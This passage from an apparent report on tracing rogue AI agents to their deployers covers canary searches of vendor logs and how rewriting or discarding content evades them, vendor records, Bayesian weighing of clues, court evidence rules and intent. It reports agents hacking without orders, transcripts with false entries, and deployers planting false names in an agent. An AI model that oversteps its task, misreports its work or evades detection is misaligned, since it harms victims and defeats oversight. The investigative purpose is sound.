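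Rewriting also damages the information the agent works with. In a test with nine signals per conversation, it more than doubled message length and removed 28 per cent of names and 27 per cent of numbers, so a scam agent might get a victim's bank or account number wrong. The vendor still found 84.7 per cent of the conversations after rewriting, compared with all of them before. In another result, at a threshold of four, it found 99.4 per cent, so this test probably used a lower threshold, which would also match more innocent sessions.

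The hacking agent solved 46 per cent of its challenges on unmarked pages. With six signals added, it solved 39 per cent, or 17 per cent with rewriting. With seven, it solved 31 per cent, or 9 per cent with rewriting. The signals themselves apparently caused part of the drop, since the agent did worse on marked pages even without rewriting. Chocron and colleagues caution that they measured these drops with different numbers of signals than in the table, so they can't say how much performance a deployer would lose by reducing detection from 96.4 to 19.2 per cent.

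The deployer could also have the agent discard any content with enough properties from the full list, without knowing which ones the investigator chose. That would stop every match, but at the strict thresholds the researchers chose for this test, the agent would also discard 84 per cent of unmarked conversations, 46 per cent of web pages and 43 per cent of hacking sessions. Someone running thousands of cheap scam agents might accept that loss, since finding new victims costs them little.

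The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find a signal. The researchers didn't compare texts of equal length, so some of the apparent success may be due to length. They also measured false matches on only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, so although the measured rate was 3.6 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8 per cent. The conversations came from a small language model imitating everyday requests for help, and a vendor's real traffic would be much more varied.

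### How many innocent accounts would match

Even a low error rate matters when a vendor searches thousands of sessions. Suppose an investigator is chatting with a romance-scam agent and works nine signals into the conversation. The vendor had 10,000 sessions active in the time window and returns those with at least six of the nine. In the tests, this rule found 79 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.20 per cent of unmarked ones:

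expected innocent matches = 10,000 × 0.002 = 20

The vendor would return about 20 unrelated sessions and, 79 per cent of the time, the agent's session as well. A session picked at random from that list would have about a 4 per cent chance of being the agent's.

The investigator can repeat the test with a new secret choice of signals and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the two tests are independent, this leaves 20 × 0.002, or 0.04, innocent sessions. But the right session has to match twice too, which happens only 0.79 × 0.79, or 62 per cent, of the time. A third test recovers most of the loss:

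| Rule | Chance of finding the right session | Expected innocent matches |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 79% | 20 |
| Two tests, both must match | 62% | 0.04 |
| Three tests, at least two must match | 89% | 0.12 |

These figures hold only if the tests are independent, which Chocron and colleagues didn't check. A long, emotional conversation could contain many of the signals by chance and match repeatedly. If 5 per cent of the innocent sessions that matched once also matched the second time, an average of one would remain instead of 0.04. The chance that a session matching both times was the agent's would then fall from about 94 to 38 per cent. Leaving a few hours between tests would help, because many of the innocent sessions would have ended by the second test.

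The calculation also assumes that the agent's vendor takes part in the search. If it doesn't, every match is wrong.

Some wrong matches would occur because someone else had entered the signals into a model. A victim who pasted the conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it was a scam would put all nine signals into a vendor's log. An investigator who used a vendor's model to write the signals into the messages, as Chocron and colleagues suggest, would do the same. The vendor could rule these sessions out by comparing the model's output with the messages the victim received. The two should match in the agent's own session, unless the deployer rewrote the messages before sending them.

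### What vendors keep and who can ask for it

The canary search works only while the vendor has its log of the session. Vendors may delete that log within weeks or, under some customers' agreements, may never store it. Searching by the model's internal activity would usually have to happen even sooner, because Chocron and colleagues expect vendors to keep that data only briefly.

The investigator can reduce this problem by choosing when to show the agent the signals. If vendors know the time in advance, they can save the relevant sessions before deleting anything. When a vendor has agreed to store nothing for a customer, it might have to search that customer's calls as they arrive, if the agreement allows it.

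The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, to record events automatically. Providers of these systems and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request the provider's logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, so an investigator would have to check whether they applied when the agent was running.

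Even when they do apply, they may not help much in finding a deployer, because a romance-scam agent would not normally fall into a high-risk category. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers to document their models and require makers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents, but they don't require a vendor to keep every customer's conversations. EU data protection law also discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

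A vendor usually doesn't need a court order to investigate and suspend a customer who breaks its terms, but giving the customer's name to someone else is harder. In the United States, investigators can generally get a customer's name and payment details from an online service with a subpoena, but need a warrant for the content of stored messages. They can also require the service to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a subpoena or warrant. The law behind these rules predates AI vendors, and how it applies to them is less settled. A victim without help from the police can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the vendor to identify the customer.

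A canary search raises another privacy problem, because the vendor examines the sessions of people nobody suspects. Chocron and colleagues propose limiting requests to authorised parties, recording each request, and reviewing matches before anyone acts on them. In the romance-scam example, the vendor's staff would still review about 20 innocent people's conversations for one test.

### When the account isn't the deployer's

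A correct match can lead to a company between the vendor and the deployer. Many businesses build products on a vendor's model, including platforms that connect models to telephone lines. If a scammer rents such a service, the vendor's log shows the platform's account, and the investigator has to ask the platform which customer was using the service. The platform may keep its records for less time than the vendor does. Chan and colleagues note that identifiers have the same problem, because the vendor would have to work with the platform to pass them on.

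The account may also be stolen, as with LameHug's leaked keys, but the session can still help identify the thief. It may contain the thief's system prompt and task, and the vendor may have recorded the internet address that sent the calls. If a customer in Portugal normally uses the account to translate product manuals, a sudden series of romantic conversations from another country supports their claim that someone stole the key. That doesn't prove the claim, because a guilty customer could leak their own key or use a server abroad.

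When an agent has been hijacked, the account belongs to the deployer, but someone else caused the harm. The vendor's log should help because it contains the text the model read before it acted. If the harmful instruction arrived in an e-mail or on a web page, the investigator can look for whoever wrote it.

A deployer who uses several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did, divides the records among them, but a match may still be possible. Harnesses often send the conversation so far with each call, so a vendor that takes over midway may receive signals from earlier messages. Two vendors might then each find a matching account, and payment details or internet addresses could link the accounts. If the deployer starts a fresh session with each switch, repeated tests may match accounts at different vendors, and the investigator can't combine those results without evidence that the accounts belong to the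 same deployer.

The canary search can't trace a self-hosted model, but Chocron and colleagues argue that many serious attackers still use vendors because hosted models are capable and convenient. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, and a lone attacker who combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that capable attackers sometimes use vendors. But they came to light partly because vendors had records of them, so they are little help in estimating how many attackers host their own models.

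Identifiers could in principle cover self-hosted agents too. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a domain, but not who they are. A similar service for agents would let websites recognise a returning self-hosted agent, but an investigator would still need records from a domain registrar, hosting company or bank to find its deployer.

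## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to name someone

An investigator who has traced an agent to a vendor account still has to decide whether to name anyone as its deployer. The evidence usually comes from several sources, and each supports only part of the chain from the model to a person.

| Evidence | Link it supports | Access it needs | How someone can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized files | Agent to vendor and account, and sometimes account to person | The machine or a copy of its disk | Planting a name, a stolen key or an invented work history |
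| The agent's statement | Any link, but only as a lead | A chat window; files and weights allow more checks | Putting a false name in its prompt or memory, or training it to lie |
| Model fingerprint | Agent to model | Replies, or the weights for the strongest tests | Imitating another model's replies, or using a model that someone else published |
| Agent identifier | Agent to a registered account | Logs from a service the agent contacted, and the issuer's records | Copying an identifier, stealing a signing key or registering under a false name |
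| Vendor log | Session to account | The vendor's cooperation or a legal order | Using a stolen account, or opening one in another person's name |

None of these reliably connects an account to the person behind it. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes an espionage case in which a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike made that connection. He found the handle "cpyy" in several intrusions and used registration data to link it to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online album had a folder called "office" with photographs of military hats and buildings, which the researcher used to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

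An investigator would have to find a similar slip in the deployer's accounts, because an agent has no photo album. Rid and Buchanan think a link to an individual can strengthen a case considerably but may not be enough by itself. They also report that two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of this kind of research.

### Combining two clues

Bayes' rule is a standard way to combine uncertain evidence. The investigator gives each suspect a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that suspect were responsible. Dividing each product by the total of all the products gives the new probabilities:

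new probability = (prior × chance of the evidence) ÷ sum of these products for all suspects

Suppose an agent has broken into an insurer's network, and the investigators suspect two of the insurer's competitors, A and B. They give A a prior probability of 0.3, B 0.2 and everyone else together 0.5. The captured agent says it works for B.

The investigators think there is a 50% chance that the agent would name B if B had deployed it, since it might not know who did or might refuse to answer. They put the chance that it would name B at 30% if A had deployed it, because A might want to frame B, and at 10% if anyone else had.

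| Deployer | Prior | Chance that the agent names B | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 38% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 42% |
| Someone else | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 21% |

B is now the leading suspect, but the deployer is still more likely to be someone else. The statement also increases suspicion of A, because A had a reason to arrange it.

The investigators then run a canary search. B's account had one session active when the agent read the canaries, and that session matches. With the rates that Chocron and colleagues measured for hacking sessions (96.4 per cent found, 3.6 per cent wrongly matched), B's probability rises to 95 per cent:

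(0.42 × 0.964) ÷ (0.42 × 0.964 + 0.58 × 0.036) = 0.95

Some of the uncertainty in this figure comes from the rate of false matches. That rate is plausibly between about 1.5 and 8 per cent, which puts B's probability between 98 and 90 per cent. The number of sessions matters more. If B had ten active sessions and the vendor reported only that at least one matched, B's probability would be 69 per cent, because ten innocent sessions have about a 31 per cent chance of producing at least one match.

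### When the clues aren't independent

The calculation assumes that the agent's session would be on B's account only if B had deployed the agent. If A had stolen B's vendor key, the session would be on B's account too and would match 96.4 per cent of the time. Someone who made an agent name B might well have also used B's account, so the investigators have to estimate how likely that is.

| Chance that A used B's account, if A deployed the agent | B | A | Someone else |
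|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 11% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 67% | 31% | 1% |
| Certain | 52% | 47% | 1% |

If A would certainly have used B's account, the search rules out nearly everyone else but can't distinguish A from B. Repeating the search wouldn't help, however accurate the canaries were.

Both clues can also come from a single source without anyone trying to frame B. Suppose the key in the agent's settings is labeled with B's name, and the agent named B because it had read the label. Its statement then shows only that it had B's key, which the canary match also shows. The investigators should count that fact once and then ask who was using the key.

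Suppose B would have used its own account 90 per cent of the time, and any other deployer had a one in ten chance of running the agent on B's key. Starting again from the priors, B's probability is 69 per cent:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If the chance of another deployer using the key were one in 100, the result would be 96 per cent. The investigators would therefore learn more by finding out whether the key had leaked than by questioning the agent again. They could also ask the hosting company who rented the agent's machine. A thief who had B's vendor key wouldn't necessarily have B's hosting account, so the rental record is more likely to be independent.

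Rid and Buchanan would object to this calculation, because they argue that no purely technical routine can calculate or quantify attribution and warn that formal models can conceal a lack of insight. Their objection is a good reason to leave "95 per cent" out of a report to a court or a minister, since the investigators guessed most of the inputs. But the calculation still shows which guess matters most, in this case the chance that someone else had the key. Investigators might never have considered that chance if they had simply felt confident about two matching clues.

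### How cyber investigators grade their confidence

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. The technical level covers how an intrusion worked, and the operational level covers how the attackers organised it and what kind of group they are. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic one, because log files can show how someone got in but rarely why.

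In the insurer's case, the investigators might be nearly certain that the agent's calls went through B's account, and think it likely that whoever ran the agent wanted the insurer's customer list. They would have to judge separately whether B's management ordered the theft, and the canary search has no bearing on that. A report that gave all three conclusions the same grade would make the last seem as well supported as the first.

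Rid and Buchanan recommend wording the conclusion in the estimative language that intelligence analysts use. American intelligence agencies give these terms probability ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. They grade their confidence separately, by the quality of the sources and reasoning. The investigators could therefore write that B was very likely the deployer but that they had low confidence in this judgment, because it depended on one search and an untested assumption about the key.

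In a 2018 guide to cyber attribution, the office of the US Director of National Intelligence reserved high confidence for cases with no reasonable alternative explanation. Moderate confidence allowed for alternatives if the evidence for them was only circumstantial. Low confidence meant that more than half the evidence pointed one way but significant gaps remained. Theft of the key is a reasonable alternative explanation, so the case against B would not qualify for high confidence until the investigators had ruled it out.

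Confidence should rise with the variety of sources, which Rid and Buchanan call the "aperture" of an investigation. In 1998, American officials discovered that intruders had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Military intelligence staff added intercepted communications and human sources to the FBI's computer evidence. They also checked old overhead images to see whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. These other sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few investigators of a rogue agent have such sources, so a private company may be unable to attribute an agent that a capable state has deployed.

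Expectations can distort the result too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators finding that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had ordered the attack, even if the evidence didn't support that conclusion. In a Bayesian calculation, this assumption would enter through the priors, where it is hard to notice. Rid and Buchanan suggest having a separate team repeat the analysis when the stakes are high. It would help if that team set its own priors before learning whom the agent had named.

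Later critics have focused on what governments and companies publish. According to a University of Oxford summary of work by Florian Egloff, a cyber security researcher, public attributions are often neither transparent nor verifiable. Policy scholars and industry experts writing on Securelist point out that security companies can group incidents by their technical features, but only states give the full account, including questions of accountability and international law. States also have political reasons for speaking or staying silent. A government's accusation may therefore be well founded even if outsiders can't check it, and a government that stays silent may still have a suspect.

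### An agent's statement in court

If the insurer sued B in a US federal court, its lawyers might want the jury to read the agent's statement. The usual objection to a statement made outside court is that it is hearsay, but the federal rules define hearsay as something a person asserts. The committee that drafts the rules also thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. Its chair explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

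A court can admit an employee's statement as evidence against the employer, but the statement can't by itself prove that the employee worked there. A judge could reasonably be at least as cautious about a software agent's statement that it works for B.

The agent may also be repeating something a person wrote. If it quotes a memory note, the court may have to treat the note as a statement by whoever wrote it. An order such as "download the customer list" is easier to admit, because an order doesn't usually assert a fact. But the insurer would still have to show that somebody at B wrote it.

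Before the jury sees the transcript, the insurer has to authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is a record of this agent's answers. Hashes and a custody record would normally be enough. Another rule lets a qualified person certify a machine's output in writing, without appearing in court. Furman's report stresses that such a certificate doesn't make the output reliable, so an authentic transcript can still contain a false name.

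The existing rules don't cleanly separate authentication from reliability. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process behind it produces an accurate result. Critics think this wording confuses the two questions, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines a proposal to abolish the provision. A committee memo warned that abolishing it could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

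Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in 2017 that juries sometimes have to rely on a machine's credibility much as they rely on a witness's. She called this machine testimony and proposed safeguards such as giving the other side access to the machine before trial. Her proposal suits a saved agent well because B's lawyers could remove the note that mentions B from their own copies, question them, and show the jury that the agent then named somebody else. This may expose a planted name more effectively than questioning exposes a human witness's lie, although it is not cross-examination under oath.

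### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require AI output to pass a reliability test when a party offers it without an expert witness and a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. The rule probably wouldn't cover the agent's claim that it works for B, because an ordinary witness can say who employs them. A fingerprint match, a canary score or a lie detector's result looks much more like expert opinion.

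In the version Furman's committee discussed in May 2026, the party offering such evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the method in similar conditions, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, a low error rate in validation studies could still be enough.

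By these standards, a comparison of two sets of weights should do fairly well, because both sides can repeat it and its developers have published its results on unrelated models. A probe that detects lies from a model's internal activity would do poorly, because such probes did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies. The canary search falls somewhere between the two, because researchers have measured its errors, but not on a vendor's real traffic.

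The rule is unlikely to help anyone soon. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters thought it premature. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that others feared it would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert, but that Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

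On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and to consult technical experts instead. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Other courts may move faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that a committee in the Canadian province expected to have the text of its rules that month.

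The US committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, 901(c), which it is keeping in reserve. If B claimed that somebody had used AI to fabricate the transcript, B would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The insurer would then have to persuade the judge that the transcript was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter has suggested could support such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in custody.

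AI writes most of any agent's transcript, so the question would be whether a given transcript accurately records what the agent produced. The draft would not help with transcripts like those METR studied, which were genuine but contained false entries.

### How much evidence each action needs

How sure the investigators need to be depends on what happens if they are wrong. One simple way to set a threshold is to compare two kinds of mistake:

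threshold = harm of acting against the wrong party ÷ (that harm + harm of failing to act against the right one)

If suspending an innocent customer for a day does one unit of harm and leaving a hostile agent running does four, suspension is justified once the probability that the customer is responsible exceeds 20 per cent. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should require about a 91 per cent probability of guilt. Institutions set stricter standards when mistakes are harder to undo, though they don't calculate those standards this way, and courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.

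| Action | Usual standard | What could satisfy it in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a vendor to suspend an account | The vendor's terms of service | A confirmed match between the account and the attack |
| Searching premises | In the US, probable cause to expect evidence at that place | The match, and a record that ties the account or machine to the address |
| Accusing B publicly | No general threshold, but B may sue for defamation | Independent records that make a stolen key unlikely |
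| Prosecuting | Proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial | Admissible evidence of who ran the agent and what they intended |
| Retaliating against a state | No agreed level of proof, but the act must be attributable to the state | Evidence that officials ran the agent or directed those who did |

The vendor can suspend the account without knowing who the deployer is. If a thief is using B's key, suspension protects B as well as the insurer. Suspension also alerts the deployer, so the vendor should preserve its records first.

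A search warrant depends on where evidence is likely to be, and the person who lives or works there may be innocent. B's offices could contain proof that B ran the agent, or signs that someone broke in and took the key, so a judge's approval of a search shouldn't count as further evidence against B.

A public accusation is harder to take back. Rid and Buchanan favour publishing details, because other experts can then test the claim and find new evidence. But they also note that when Kaspersky published a report on a group it called Careto in 2014, the group dismantled its operation within an hour. Investigators who still need evidence from the deployer's servers should therefore copy them before naming anyone.

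Prosecutors in the US can charge someone on probable cause, but under federal policy they should do so only if they expect the admissible evidence to secure a conviction. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant still managed to give the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted, though the government later dropped the case. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed the fabrication. A captured agent's confession could be just as persuasive to people who don't know how easily a deployer can plant a false one.

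Accusing a state is a political decision as well as a factual one. Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe public attribution as a trade-off between several considerations, so being sure of the culprit doesn't settle whether to name it. EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of National Attribution Policies* similarly notes that a government's written policy may lead it to postpone or decline an accusation. Interface, a think tank, notes that states usually accuse their adversaries, and recommends that they explain and substantiate the claim. Retaliation needs at least as much care, because a state that takes otherwise unlawful countermeasures against the wrong country has itself broken international law.

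Identifying an individual may not be enough to hold a state responsible. Rid and Buchanan cite the 1914 assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, which raised the question of whether the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, was acting for Serbia. An investigator who traces an agent to an army officer's account would likewise have to find out whether the officer was acting on the army's behalf or independently.

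### Deployment and intent

Even if the investigators rule out a stolen key and prove that B deployed the agent, B might say that it asked only for a report on the insurer's published prices and that the agent broke into the network by itself. That could be true. OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face without orders, and Shambaugh thought MJ Rathbun had probably published its article without direction.

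The difference can decide a criminal case. The main US hacking law, for example, generally requires that a person accessed a computer without authorisation intentionally or knowingly, so carelessness isn't enough. Evidence that B deployed the agent could therefore be too little for a hacking prosecution but still help the insurer win a civil claim for negligence, if B had failed to take reasonable precautions.

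The amount of damage is a poor guide to what the deployer wanted. Rid and Buchanan point out that attackers may fail to cause the damage they intended, or cause damage by accident while exploring a system they don't understand. Saudi Aramco's executives, for example, suspected that the attackers who hit the company in 2012 had also meant to sabotage its oil production controls. An agent can also choose a harmful method that its deployer never considered.

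The best evidence of intent is usually what the deployer wrote before the harm and did after learning of it. An instruction to get the customer list "by any means" would count against B, though a jury might accept that B meant any lawful means. If the agent sent B a summary that mentioned stolen passwords, and B replied "keep going", B would find it hard to claim ignorance of the later thefts. The investigators would need to show that a person read the summary and wrote the reply, since another agent could have done both.

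Rerunning the agent can help show what B should have expected. If the agent breaks into a simulated network in 38 of 40 runs with B's original instructions, B would probably have seen the danger in any reasonable test. If it does so in only one run, B's account is more believable. To show what B actually knew, the investigators would still need B's own test records or messages, or a witness who worked there.
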